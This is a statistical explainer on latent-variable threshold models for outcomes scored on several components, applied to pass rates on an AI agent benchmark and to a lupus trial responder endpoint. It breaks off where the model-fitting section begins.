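# Latent-variable threshold models for AI evaluations scored on several components

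## Scores with several components and the pass/fail rule

A latent-variable threshold model is a statistical model for outcomes that have several scores of different kinds, such as a measurement, a 1-to-5 rating and a yes/no check. It treats each rating or check as reflecting an unobserved continuous score, called the latent score. The observed category changes when the latent score crosses a value called a cut-point. Clinical-trial statisticians use these models when a patient must meet several criteria at once to count as a success. Many benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI), the sets of tasks developers use to compare their systems, work in much the same way. A judge scores each output on several components, a rule reduces those scores to a single pass or fail, and the main reported result is the percentage of outputs that pass. A model of the component scores can also estimate this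 percentage, often with much less uncertainty than a count of the passes.

### One benchmark and one clinical endpoint

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, gave AI agents (models that browse the web and use tools on their own) 77 tasks of the sort a person might give an assistant. In one task, the agent must find one to three studio apartments from public listings, with monthly and move-in costs under a cap. Many different answers would be acceptable, so the curators wrote down beforehand what any acceptable answer must achieve and grouped those criteria into components, 4.3 per task on average. They also described what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5 on each component. A language model judge, GPT-5.4, reads the output along with the results of automatic checks on whether the arithmetic is correct and whether the cited pages support the claims. It then gives each component a whole-number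 score from 1 to 5.

The composite pass rule, the rule that turns all the components into one verdict, has two parts. The weighted average of the ratings must reach 85% of the maximum, which means 4.25 out of 5, and no component may fall below 3. With ratings $x_k$ and weights $w_k$ that sum to 1, an output passes if

$\sum_k w_k x_k \ge 4.25$ and $\min_k x_k \ge 3$.

On a task with four equally weighted components, ratings of 5, 4, 4, 4 average 4.25 and pass. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 have the same average but fail because of the 2. Ratings of 4 on every component average 80% and also fail. There is also a gate, a check that an output must pass regardless of its other merits. A file in the wrong format fails this check and gets 0 on every component.

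The clinical example comes from systemic lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease that flares and subsides and can affect many organs, so that no single measurement settles whether a patient is better. Furie, Petri and colleagues (2009), in *Novel Evidence-Based Systemic Lupus Erythematosus Responder Index*, combined three measurements into one definition of a responder. A later trial of the drug anifrolumab, known as MUSE and reported in *Anifrolumab, an Anti–Interferon‐α Receptor Monoclonal Antibody*, added a condition on steroids. A patient in MUSE responded if, at week 24, all of the following held:

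- The Disease Activity Index (SLEDAI), a total over the signs and symptoms of lupus, had fallen by at least 4 points.
- The Physician's Global Assessment, a mark the doctor makes on a line from 0 (no activity) to 3 (severe), had risen by less than 0.3.
- The BILAG index, which grades each organ system from A (the most severe) to E, showed no new A and at most one new B.
- The patient's dose of oral steroids had stayed below 10 mg a day, and no higher than at week 1, from week 12 onwards.

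These components use three types of scale. A continuous score can take any value in a range, and the differences between values are meaningful. An ordinal score has ordered categories that may not be evenly spaced, so the step from a 3 to a 4 on an EverydayBench component may be a smaller improvement than the step from a 4 to a 5. A binary score is either yes or no. McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) proposed the latent-variable analysis of this endpoint in *Employing a latent variable framework to improve efficiency in composite endpoint analysis*. They class the SLEDAI and the physician's mark as continuous, BILAG as ordinal and the steroid condition as binary.

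The labels are partly a convention. The 2000 version of the SLEDAI adds up 24 descriptors from nine organ systems. Touma, Gladman and Urowitz (2012) point out in *Development validation and reliability of the Systemic Lupus Erythematosus Disease Activity Index* that it registers improvement in a descriptor only after the symptom has gone completely. Such a score moves in jumps, so calling it continuous is an approximation, though trial statisticians evidently find it good enough to work with.

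| | EverydayBench | Lupus endpoint in MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that receives the scores | One agent's output on one task | One patient |
| Components | About four ordinal ratings, defined separately for each task | Two continuous, one ordinal, one binary, the same for every patient |
| Composite pass rule | Weighted average of at least 85%, and no rating below 3 | Every criterion satisfied |
| Can a strong component make up for a weak one? | Yes, as long as the weak one reaches 3 | No |
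| Pass rate | Share of tasks passed | Share of patients who respond |

### Why reduce the scores to a pass or a fail

Statisticians have objected for decades to reducing good measurements to two categories. People who design trials and benchmarks still do it, mostly for non-statistical reasons.

One argument for a pass/fail rule is that a user either can use a piece of work or cannot. Huang and colleagues frame their benchmark around when delivered work counts as completed. In one task, a user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays, and asks for a quick market check. If local rules forbid renting out a whole home, the plan fails however good the market is. GPT-6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, noted only that the property must be legally eligible and did not look up the rules. Averaging the component scores would still give this response most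 of the credit, because its market figures are tidy.

A related worry is compensation, where a good result on one component hides serious harm on another. Furie and colleagues chose each part of their index to prevent this: the SLEDAI to measure overall improvement, BILAG to detect new trouble in organs that had been quiet, and the physician's assessment to detect a general decline that both indices had missed. Among patients on placebo, 34 improved by at least 4 SLEDAI points, but 9 of those got worse on BILAG, on the physician's assessment or on both. Among patients on the drug belimumab, it was 8 of 116. The full index therefore separated the groups better (46% of patients responded on the drug, 29% on placebo) than the SLEDAI criterion did alone (49% and 40%). But Furie and colleagues constructed the index after the trial, from the same patients, so some of the extra separation may result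 from how they constructed it. EverydayBench's floor of 3 serves the same purpose, though it changed the result of few runs.

A single pass/fail verdict per patient also gives a trial one primary outcome, so it needs only one test. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, sets out the problems with testing several outcomes. If a drug does nothing and a trial tests it on one outcome at the usual significance level, the chance of a falsely favourable result is 2.5%. With two independent outcomes, either of which would count as a success, the chance is about 5%, and with ten it is about 22%. Requiring success on every outcome separately removes that problem but lowers statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Two independent outcomes with 80% power each have only 64% power together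 (0.8 × 0.8). A single verdict can also lose power if its components do not tend to move together, and the FDA's position is that clinical considerations should generally decide whether such an endpoint is appropriate.

Wason, McMenamin and Dodd (2020), in *Analysis of responder-based endpoints*, add that a pass/fail result is easy to understand. People outside the specialty can understand "forty per cent of patients responded" without explanation, but a mean change of 3.1 points on a disease index means little to them.

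### What 42 passes out of 77 can establish

In EverydayBench the best result was 42 passes in 77 tasks, or 54.5%, which two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both reached. The pass rate proper is the probability $p$ that an output satisfies the composite pass rule, and 54.5% is an estimate of it. Another 77 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a proportion from $n$ independent tasks it is

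$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n} = \sqrt{0.545 \times 0.455 / 77} \approx 0.057$,

or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) either side of the estimate, here from 43% to 66%. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, intervals built this way would contain the true pass rate in about 95% of the repetitions.

This calculation treats the 77 tasks as a simple random sample from a large pool. The curators wrote the tasks by hand, so no such pool exists. The standard error still gives a fair sense of how much the result depends on having these 77 tasks rather than 77 similar ones.

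GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are next on the leaderboard with 38 passes each, 5.2 points behind the leaders. If the results were independent, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 8 points, so a gap this size could easily be due to chance. On the same assumption, a model would have to trail the leaders by about 12 tasks for the difference to reach the conventional threshold of significance. Comparing the models task by task is more sensitive, because they all attempted the same tasks, but it would not make this gap significant either. The strongest evidence for a difference would come if the two models agreed on 73 tasks and the leader won the other four. Even then, two equally good models would split those four tasks so that the same model won them all one time in eight, so no analysis of the passes and fails alone could tell these models apart.

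Trials usually express such comparisons as an odds ratio. The odds of passing are the passes divided by the fails, which gives 42/35 = 1.20 for the leaders and 38/39 = 0.97 for the runners-up. Their ratio is 1.23, where 1 would mean no difference. If we again treat the results as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 2.3, so the data are about as compatible with the leaders being clearly worse as with their being much better.

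The odds ratio is popular because logistic regression, the standard tool for yes/no outcomes, produces it directly. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a sum of terms:

$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + bT$,

where $T$ is 1 for the new treatment (or one AI model) and 0 for the comparison. The number $e^b$ is then the odds ratio. Further terms can account for differences that existed beforehand. For the lupus endpoint, McMenamin and colleagues include each patient's starting values on the two continuous measures. They call this the standard binary method, and the name also covers a plain proportion such as 42/77. Whichever form it takes, the analysis receives a single 0 or 1 for each patient or output. A run that scored 84% and a run that scored 30% enter as the same 0.

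The practical consequence is low statistical power. Suppose one model truly passes 55% of such tasks and another 45%, a difference most users would care about. With 77 tasks per model and independent results, the standard comparison would detect this difference about one time in four. Raising the power to 80% would take roughly 390 tasks per model, five times as many. Adding them would be a lot of work, because each EverydayBench task already needed at least three curators, who had to reach consensus at every step.

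### Keeping the question and changing the method

The alternative is to get more information from the existing scores. A distinction from *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, helps here. The estimand is what a study sets out to estimate, the estimator is the method of calculation, and the estimate is the resulting number. In EverydayBench the estimand is the pass rate under the 85% rule with its floor of 3, and counting passes is one estimator of it.

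A latent-variable threshold model estimates the same quantity as the standard binary method, which applies the pass rule to every output and then analyses the verdicts. McMenamin and colleagues instead fit a joint model to the components, then use it to calculate the probability that all the criteria are met. The doctors' definition of a responder does not change. Wason and colleagues stress that the gain in precision requires no additional data. In the MUSE trial, the estimate of the treatment effect was 2.5 times as precise as the binary method's.

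Counting passes requires hardly any assumptions, whereas the model assumes that the scores, observed and unobserved, follow a particular joint distribution. If they do not, its estimate of the pass rate can be wrong.

Holding the estimand fixed also takes some care, because the two methods estimate slightly different odds ratios. The logistic regression for the lupus trial compares patients with the same starting values. The latent-variable method averages the predicted probabilities over all patients and forms the odds ratio from those averages. The two odds ratios can differ even when both models are correct. This problem does not arise with pass rates averaged over the same patients or tasks.

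Comparing mean scores would be a much easier way to narrow the intervals, since a mean uses every rating and needs no elaborate model, but it doesn't measure how often outputs pass. The outputs with ratings 5, 4, 4, 4 and 5, 5, 5, 2 have the same mean, yet EverydayBench accepts only one of them. Rankings can also shift. GPT-6 Sol running in the Qwen Code agent software came eighth by pass rate and seventeenth by mean score. Wason and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that test each component separately and combine the test statistics, since these lose the clinical meaning of the endpoint and give no efficient estimate of the probability of response. A developer who wants to know whether a model is improving in general may well prefer the mean, but someone deciding whether to delegate an apartment search needs to know how often the result will be usable. ICH advises deciding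 which question to answer before choosing an analysis, rather than picking the question because its analysis is convenient.

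## Theory: how much information a threshold discards

The simplest case is a single continuous component with one threshold. An output passes if its score $X$ is at least $c$. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The pass rate is then

$p = \Phi(z)$, with $z = (\mu - c)/\sigma$,

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The number $z$ is the distance from the threshold up to the mean, in standard deviations. If the mean sits exactly on the threshold, $z$ is 0 and half the outputs pass. If the mean is 0.84 standard deviations above it, 80% pass.

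### One threshold, two estimates

Someone with $n$ scores can count the passes, which gives a proportion with variance $p(1-p)/n$. Or they can put the mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores into the formula, which gives $\hat{p} = \Phi((\bar{x} - c)/s)$.

The variance of this second estimate takes a few steps to work out. The sample mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$, the sample standard deviation has variance of about $\sigma^2/(2n)$, and with normal data the two errors are independent. An error of $\delta$ in the mean moves $z$ by $\delta/\sigma$, while an error of $\delta$ in the standard deviation moves it by about $-z\delta/\sigma$. The estimated $z$ therefore has variance $(1 + z^2/2)/n$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $\phi(z)$ times as much, where $\phi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. So

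$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \phi(z)^2\,(1 + z^2/2)/n$.

The relative precision is the first variance divided by the second. A value of 1.57 means that the count needs 57% more outputs to be as precise as the model.

| Pass rate | $z$ | $n$ × variance, count | $n$ × variance, normal model | Relative precision | The same if $\sigma$ were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.159 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
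| 80% | 0.84 | 0.160 | 0.106 | 1.51 | 2.04 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.0475 | 0.0250 | 1.90 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.0099 | 0.0026 | 3.8 | 14 |

The ratio is the same for a pass rate of 20% as for 80%, and it never falls below about 1.5. If the scores are normal, counting passes therefore wastes at least a third of the data. Suppose EverydayBench gave each output one normally distributed score, and 54.5% of the 77 outputs passed. Using the scores instead of counting passes would reduce the standard error from 5.7 to 4.5 points and narrow the 95% interval from 43–66% to 46–63%, which is still too wide to separate the leaders from the runners-up.

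The ratio rises in the tail because the count then depends on very few failures. At a true pass rate of 99%, a set of 77 outputs contains 0.77 failures on average, and nearly half of all such sets contain none. The normal model uses all 77 scores to estimate the mean and standard deviation, then calculates how much of the curve lies below the threshold. Errors in the standard deviation matter more the further the threshold is from the mean, which is why the ratio at 99% is 3.8 instead of the 14 it would be if the standard deviation were known. The result is still an extrapolation, because there are too few scores near the threshold to provide much of a check on the curve's shape there.

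Wason and colleagues trace the idea to Suissa's 1991 paper *Binary methods for continuous outcomes*, and add that researchers rarely use it. Other statisticians later developed it as the "distributional approach". *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* (Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock, 2015) applies it to low birth weight, meaning under 2,500 g, among babies born at term. The 983 babies of non-smokers weighed 3,452 g on average and the 494 babies of smokers 3,267 g, with standard deviations of about 440 g in both groups. From these figures alone, the normal model puts the difference in the risk of low birth weight at 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. Counting small babies at those rates would give a standard error of about 1.0, so a count would need more than five times as many babies to be as precise. The gain is larger than the table shows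 for a single group because both groups share one standard deviation, and an error in it largely cancels out of the difference.

A formula can also overstate the gain in precision. *Estimation of survival functions for events based on a continuous outcome* (2025) extends the approach to the time until a measurement crosses a threshold. In one example, the usual standard error at the fourth time point was 0.038. The formula gave 0.021, but resampling the data gave 0.030, which lowers the apparent relative precision from 3.3 to 1.6.

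Wason and Seaman (2013), in *Using continuous data on tumour measurements to improve inference*, moved from one component to a composite pass rule. A cancer patient counts as a responder only if the tumours shrink by more than 30% and no new ones appear. They modelled the shrinkage as continuous and the other failures as yes/no, and called this the augmented binary method. In their simulations with 75 patients, the confidence interval was 17% narrower than the one from counting responders when a third of patients responded, and 27% narrower when a fifth did. In the second case, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.4% of the time, so some of the extra narrowing overstated the precision.

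### The case against dichotomising

Statisticians call cutting a continuous score in two "dichotomising". Their estimates of the information lost can look inconsistent because some are given as the share of data discarded and others as the increase in sample size needed to compensate. *The cost of dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates that splitting one of two correlated normal variables at its mean loses as much statistical power as discarding 38% of the cases, and splitting both loses as much as discarding 60%. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) compares a split at the median to discarding a third of the data. *Disappointing dichotomies* (Senn, 2003) estimates that the sample must be at least 40% larger, while Wason and colleagues give a minimum of 35%.

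Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the share of information lost with the extra observations needed to make up for it. A split at the mean keeps $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the information about a shift in a normal mean. It loses 36%, but making up for that takes 57% more observations, because $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$. Wason and colleagues cite Altman and Royston for their 35%, but a study that discards a third of its data needs 50% more observations to make up for it. Wason and Seaman equate an interval 17% narrower with a sample 37% larger. The sample would have to be about 45% larger ($1/0.83^2 \approx 1.45$), because the width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With these corrections, the method's advantage appears somewhat larger than its proponents suggest.

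The most extensive evidence from practice is in a blog post by Erik van Zwet (2026), *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, about a paper he wrote with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. They examined 21,435 randomised trials, two thirds of which had a binary outcome. The trials with binary outcomes had more patients on average than the others, but larger standard errors and fewer significant results. This suggests a loss of information but doesn't measure it, because the two groups of trials studied different treatments and many binary outcomes, such as death, never had a continuous score behind them.

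Senn also objects that a threshold can misidentify who responds to a drug. Even if every patient in a trial benefited equally, measurement error would put some above the threshold and others below it, and a reader might conclude that the drug works only for some. Modelling the scores does not remove this problem, because the model estimates how often an observed score passes, and observed scores include measurement error.

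People usually defend thresholds by pointing to their practical uses. Sauzet and colleagues list easier interpretation, deciding whom to treat (for instance, anyone with systolic blood pressure above 160), and counting how many people in a population have a problem. In *Dichotomising continuous data while retaining statistical power using a distributional approach*, Peacock, Sauzet and colleagues (2012) accept all the statistical objections but still hold that thresholds are too common in medicine to ignore.

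Senn calls "clinical relevance" a mantra. He points out that blood pressure matters only as a predictor of strokes and organ damage, and that the full measurement predicts these better than whether it crosses a threshold. This is a strong argument against arbitrary cut-offs, but it is weaker when crossing the threshold changes what someone can do, as when an apartment costs more than the user can pay.

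Even where the threshold is justified, the data need not be binary. A commenter on van Zwet's post gives the example of a track coach who must decide whether to select a runner for the Olympics, but does not use a stopwatch that shows only "fast" or "slow".

Another commenter, Mathias, shows that a comparison of means can miss a difference in spread. Suppose two groups both have a mean of 0, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2. Then 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below −0.5. Comparing these proportions would detect the difference with 80% power given 443 people per group. A normal model that allows each group its own standard deviation would estimate the same proportions and need only about 290 per group. *Should responder analyses be conducted on continuous outcomes?* (Abugov, Clark and colleagues, 2023) defines the benefit of a treatment as the difference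 between means, and by that definition the two groups are identical.

### What an ordinal scale keeps

A 1-to-5 rating has already lost some information before anyone applies a pass rule. Cox (1957) asked how to divide a normal variable into a few groups while losing as little as possible. A formula in Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, gives the answer for any set of cut-points. If category $k$ lies between cut-points $a_{k-1}$ and $a_k$, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and contains a share $\pi_k$ of the outputs, the scale keeps a fraction

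$I = \sum_k \frac{(\phi(a_{k-1}) - \phi(a_k))^2}{\pi_k}$

of the information about a shift in the mean of the latent score. The outermost cut-points are at minus and plus infinity, where $\phi$ is 0. There is a simple way to picture $I$. Replace every latent score by the average latent score in its category; $I$ is the fraction of the original variance that remains. The best possible cut-points give these results:

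| Categories | Share of outputs in each, lowest to highest | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% |
| 4 | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 88% |
| 5 | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 92% |

Altman and Royston say that the loss with four or five groups can be quite small, and these figures support this. The choice of cut-points matters little as long as the outputs are well spread. Five equal groups keep 90% of the information, slightly less than the best arrangement, because, as *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* explains, larger groups in the middle leave the outer groups smaller and more extreme.

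A five-point scale keeps less information when the ratings are bunched. Suppose a lenient judge gives the ratings 1 to 5 to 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 70% of outputs. By the formula, these ratings keep 64% of the information, no better than a well-placed yes/no check. Most of the variation is among the 70% of outputs that all got the top rating, while three of the five categories cover only the worst 10%. The full scale may still be much more informative than pass/fail results. If a rating of 4 is enough to pass, 90% of these outputs pass, and the pass/fail results alone keep only 34% of the information.

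The formula assumes that the noise is the same all along the scale. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* describes an exception. The Alda score rates how well patients respond to lithium. In simulated data where raters agreed better at one end of the scale, a yes/no split near that end had more power than the full scale. When agreement was equally good at both ends, the full scale had more power.

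These percentages describe information about a shift in the mean and do not carry over directly to the pass rate. For one AI model with one 1-to-5 rating, a latent-variable model estimates four cut-points from five observed shares. The shares add up to 100%, so only four are free, and the fitted cut-points reproduce them exactly. The estimated pass rate is therefore the same as the pass rate obtained by counting, so modelling one ordinal component in isolation gains nothing.

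A gain becomes possible when two AI models are assumed to share the same cut-points, so that a single shift in the latent score has to account for the differences in all four shares. This assumption can be wrong. *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) tested a similar one, proportional odds, under which the odds ratio between two treatments is the same at every cut-point. In simulated trials where proportional odds held, the ordinal analysis had more power than any yes/no split, but some splits had more power when it failed. When a treatment made only the worst outcome rarer and all the others slightly more common, the most powerful analysis compared the worst outcome with everything else, though nobody could have known beforehand to choose that split.

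### Two components under one rule

Suppose an output must meet two independent criteria to pass, and 80% of outputs meet each one. The pass rate is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$, and the estimate from counting passes among $n$ outputs has variance $0.64 \times 0.36/n = 0.230/n$.

The alternative is to estimate the two rates separately and multiply them. An error in the first rate changes the product by 0.8 times as much, and so does an error in the second, so the product has variance

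$0.8^2 V_1 + 0.8^2 V_2$,

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances of the two separate estimates. From the first table, each is $0.160/n$ for a binary component and $0.106/n$ for a continuous one with normal scores. Two continuous components give a total of $0.136/n$, one of each gives $0.170/n$, and two binary components give $0.205/n$. Dividing these into 0.230 gives the middle column below.

| Components | Relative precision, independence assumed | Relative precision, correlation estimated |
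|---|---|---|
| Both continuous | 1.70 | 1.62 |
| One continuous, one binary | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| Both binary | 1.13 | 1.00 |

One binary component halves the gain, because its uncertainty is the same as before and now makes up most of the total. The last row has two yes/no checks, so there are no finer measurements to recover, yet the estimate is 13% more precise than the count.

That gain comes entirely from assuming independence. The count uses only the outputs that met both criteria. Under independence, an output that met only the first criterion also helps, because it is evidence about the first rate, and the second rate does not depend on the first result. The right-hand column shows what happens when the analyst estimates the correlation, whose true value is zero, from the data instead of assuming independence. The continuous components keep most of their advantage, but the two binary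 ones lose all of theirs. Two rates and a correlation are enough to reproduce any two-by-two table, so the fitted pass rate is again the observed one.

The gain in precision from multiplying pass rates grows with the number of components. With four independent yes/no checks, each met 80% of the time, multiplying the four rates gives a relative precision of 1.44, nearly as high as with a single continuous measurement. If the same outputs tend to fail several checks, however, the product is too low, and its narrow interval is centred on the wrong value.

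### Every gain needs an assumption

With complete data and no assumption about how the scores are distributed, no estimator of the pass rate is more precise in large samples than the plain count. This holds for any number of components and any composite pass rule.

Any score distribution has variants in which passing outputs are slightly more common but the distribution of scores among the passes, and among the fails, is unchanged. Among these variants, whether a failing output scored 84% or 30% gives no information about the pass rate, because each score makes up the same share of the fails in every variant. Only whether an output passed is informative, so estimating the pass rate is the same problem as estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, and the best achievable variance is $p(1-p)/n$. An analyst who assumes nothing about the distribution cannot rule these variants out, so the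 same limit applies.

A normal model rules out changes that make passes more common without altering the pattern of scores on either side of the threshold. Such a change would put a sudden step in the curve at the threshold, and a normal curve has no steps. Under normality, a cluster of scores just below the threshold therefore implies a certain number just above it. Near misses count as evidence about the pass rate only because of this assumed shape.

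How much information a threshold discards depends on the shape of the distribution. Eubank's formula covers any smooth distribution with a known spread. A split at the median keeps 64% of the information under a normal curve and 75% under a logistic curve, which looks similar but has slightly heavier tails. Under a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and still heavier tails, the split keeps all the information. The figure of 1.57 is therefore specific to the normal curve. The choice of curve can also change the estimate itself. When Sauzet and colleagues compared obesity in women who had given birth before with obesity in first-time mothers, the risk ratio was 1.66 with a normal curve fitted to the inverse of body mass index and 1.40 with a skewed curve fitted to the index directly.

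The condition about complete data also matters, because continuous scores can help fill in missing results even when the final analysis only counts passes. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of an Incomplete Binary Outcome Dichotomized From an Underlying Continuous Variable*, simulated diabetes trials in which patients aimed for a blood-sugar measure below 7%, with up to 15% of the values missing by the last visit. One method filled in the missing blood-sugar values from the patient's other visits and then applied the threshold. The other modelled only the pass/fail results from each visit, and its mean squared error was 10 to 15% higher. The first method kept its advantage when the simulated values were skewed or heavy-tailed, although with heavy tails it underestimated a true difference of 19.7 percentage points by about 0.9 points.

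## Theory: the joint model of continuous, ordinal and binary components

Whether an output passes depends on all its scores together, so estimating the pass rate from the components requires a joint model, which gives the probability of every combination of scores. The earliest such method for composite endpoints models the components in sequence, each conditional on those before it. The latent-variable threshold model instead assumes that a continuous score underlies each component, and models these underlying scores with one multivariate normal distribution.

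### Components in sequence: the augmented binary method

Wason and Seaman designed the augmented binary method for cancer trials in which doctors measure a patient's tumours at the start, halfway through treatment and at the end. Call the starting size $z_0$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the logarithms of the two later sizes divided by the starting size. A response requires $y_2$ to be below $\log 0.7$, which is the 30% shrinkage, with no other failure such as a new tumour or serious toxicity. The method uses three models:

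- a normal model for $y_1$ and $y_2$ together, with means that depend on $z_0$;
- a logistic regression for the chance of some other failure in the first half of treatment, given $z_0$;
- a logistic regression for the chance of such a failure in the second half, given the tumour size at the halfway point.

An integral combines them:

$P(\text{response}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \int_{-\infty}^{\log 0.7} P(\text{no failure in first half}) \; P(\text{no failure in second half} \mid y_1) \; f(y_1, y_2) \, dy_2 \, dy_1$,

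where $f$ is the normal density of the two measurements. The calculation takes every pair of measurements that ends in enough shrinkage, multiplies the density of that pair by the chance of avoiding all other failures, and adds up the results. The halfway measurement connects the parts. If larger tumours at that point make new ones more likely, and also make it less likely that the patient will end below the threshold, the integral takes both into account. Wason and Jenkins (2016), in *Improving the power of clinical trials of rheumatoid arthritis by using data*, make the same connection with a disease score at 12 weeks, which helps to predict whether a patient will need rescue medication before week 24.

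The tumour model has ten parameters for one treatment and fourteen for a comparison of two, so Wason and Seaman recommend at least 50 patients per arm. When a tumour disappears completely, which is the best possible result, the logarithm of its size ratio is undefined, so they substitute the smallest ratio among the other patients. This does little harm as long as complete disappearance is rare.

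The lupus trial counted only the week-24 results, so there is no halfway measurement to connect the parts. For comparison, McMenamin and colleagues used a version that keeps one continuous component, the SLEDAI, and merges the other three criteria into a single yes/no indicator. Its logistic regression for the indicator includes the treatment and the starting values, but not the final SLEDAI. The integral therefore reduces to a product of two probabilities, which is correct only if the merged criteria are independent of the SLEDAI among patients with the same treatment and starting values. In simulations by McMenamin and colleagues, this version's intervals missed the true effect too often. They suspect that the model is misspecified, and leaving out the final SLEDAI may well be the reason.

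### Twenty-four possible orders

Merging three criteria into one indicator discards the physician's mark and the BILAG grades. To keep them, an analyst could extend the sequence to all four components, modelling the first, then the second given the first, and so on. The components can be ordered in $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways. McMenamin and colleagues point out that different orders may lead to different conclusions, and that statisticians have no agreed way to choose among them.

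The order of the components matters only because of the standard models that analysts use at each step. In probability theory, every order describes the same joint distribution. Suppose two analysts have the same data, in which each output has a continuous score and a yes/no check. The first starts with the score and might fit a normal curve to it, then a logistic regression for the check given the score. The second starts with the check and might estimate how often outputs meet it, then fit one normal curve to the scores of those that do and another to the scores of those that don't. In the second model, the scores overall follow a mixture of two normal curves instead of a single one, so a different share of them lies above the threshold.

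A latent-variable threshold model does not require the components to be put in order, because it describes them all at once. Karl Pearson treated observed categories as intervals of an unseen continuous scale in a 1904 paper on heredity and Mendel's laws. Ashford and Sowden applied this idea to several outcomes at once in 1970 under the name multivariate probit analysis (a probit model treats a yes-or-no outcome as whether a normally distributed variable exceeds a threshold), and Chib and Greenberg developed it further in 1998. Versions that include directly observed continuous scores are called conditional grouped continuous models.

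In *Employing latent variable models to improve efficiency in composite endpoint analysis* (2019), the preprint of the lupus paper, McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues cite a 1991 complaint that medical statisticians neglected the multivariate probit model, and they believe the complaint still holds. They also consider models with a single latent variable behind all the components. The simplest requires every pair of components to have the same correlation, which they think is unlikely in practice. Earlier work mostly used the joint normal distribution to study the outcomes one by one, not to estimate how often a patient meets every criterion.

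### The latent-variable threshold model

For the lupus endpoint, let $Y_1$ be the change in the SLEDAI and $Y_2$ the change in the physician's mark. Let $Y_3^*$ be the latent score behind the BILAG grade and $Y_4^*$ the latent score behind the steroid condition, with a star for anything unobserved. Lower is better on all four. Each has its own equation:

$Y_1 = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 T + \alpha_2 y_{10} + \varepsilon_1$

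$Y_2 = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 y_{20} + \varepsilon_2$

$Y_3^* = \gamma_1 T + \varepsilon_3$

$Y_4^* = \psi_0 + \psi_1 T + \varepsilon_4$

Here $T$ is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, $y_{10}$ and $y_{20}$ are the patient's starting values, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are errors. The treatment has a separate effect on each component ($\alpha_1$, $\beta_1$, $\gamma_1$ and $\psi_1$), so the model allows for a drug that improves the SLEDAI but does not affect steroid use.

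BILAG has four cut-points, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_4$. A patient has grade E if $Y_3^*$ is below $\tau_1$, grade D if it is between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, grade C between $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$, and grade B between $\tau_3$ and $\tau_4$. Patients with $Y_3^*$ above $\tau_4$ are in a fifth category and fail the BILAG criterion. The steroid condition has a single cut-point at 0, and a patient meets the condition if $Y_4^*$ is below 0.

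The model then assumes joint normality: the four errors follow one multivariate normal distribution with means of zero. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$, 1 and 1, and their correlations are

$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho_{12} & \rho_{13} & \rho_{14} \\ \rho_{12} & 1 & \rho_{23} & \rho_{24} \\ \rho_{13} & \rho_{23} & 1 & \rho_{34} \\ \rho_{14} & \rho_{24} & \rho_{34} & 1 \end{pmatrix}$.

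Multiplying each correlation by the two corresponding standard deviations gives the covariance matrix. The correlation between the two latent errors, $\rho_{34}$, is a polychoric correlation, which the analyst infers from two sets of categories by assuming that normal scores underlie them. The model has 21 parameters (nine in the equations, four cut-points, two standard deviations and six correlations), compared with four in the logistic regression for the same trial.

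### Fixing the latent scale

A latent score has no units. Doubling every latent BILAG score and every cut-point would leave each patient in the same category, and so would adding 10 to all of them. The data therefore cannot determine the scale or the origin, and the analyst has to fix both. McMenamin and colleagues fix the scale by setting the error variance of each latent score to 1. To fix the origin, they leave the intercept out of the BILAG equation and estimate all four cut-points. For the steroid condition, they set the cut-point to 0 and estimate the intercept. These choices do not affect the estimated pass rate.

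Using the same cut-points and latent variance in both arms does restrict the model, though, because a single shift must then explain every difference in BILAG grades between the arms. The model would not fit a drug that made both severe flares and complete remission rarer. The steroid condition has only one share per arm to match, and an intercept and a treatment effect can match both shares exactly. A single yes/no component therefore gives no evidence about whether its latent score is normal.

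McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) write the model for any number of continuous, ordinal and binary components in *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model*. Their version lets the correlations and the standard deviations of the continuous components differ between arms, but keeps the latent variances at 1 in both.

### Fitting the model

The analyst looks for the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. For one patient, the contribution to this likelihood is

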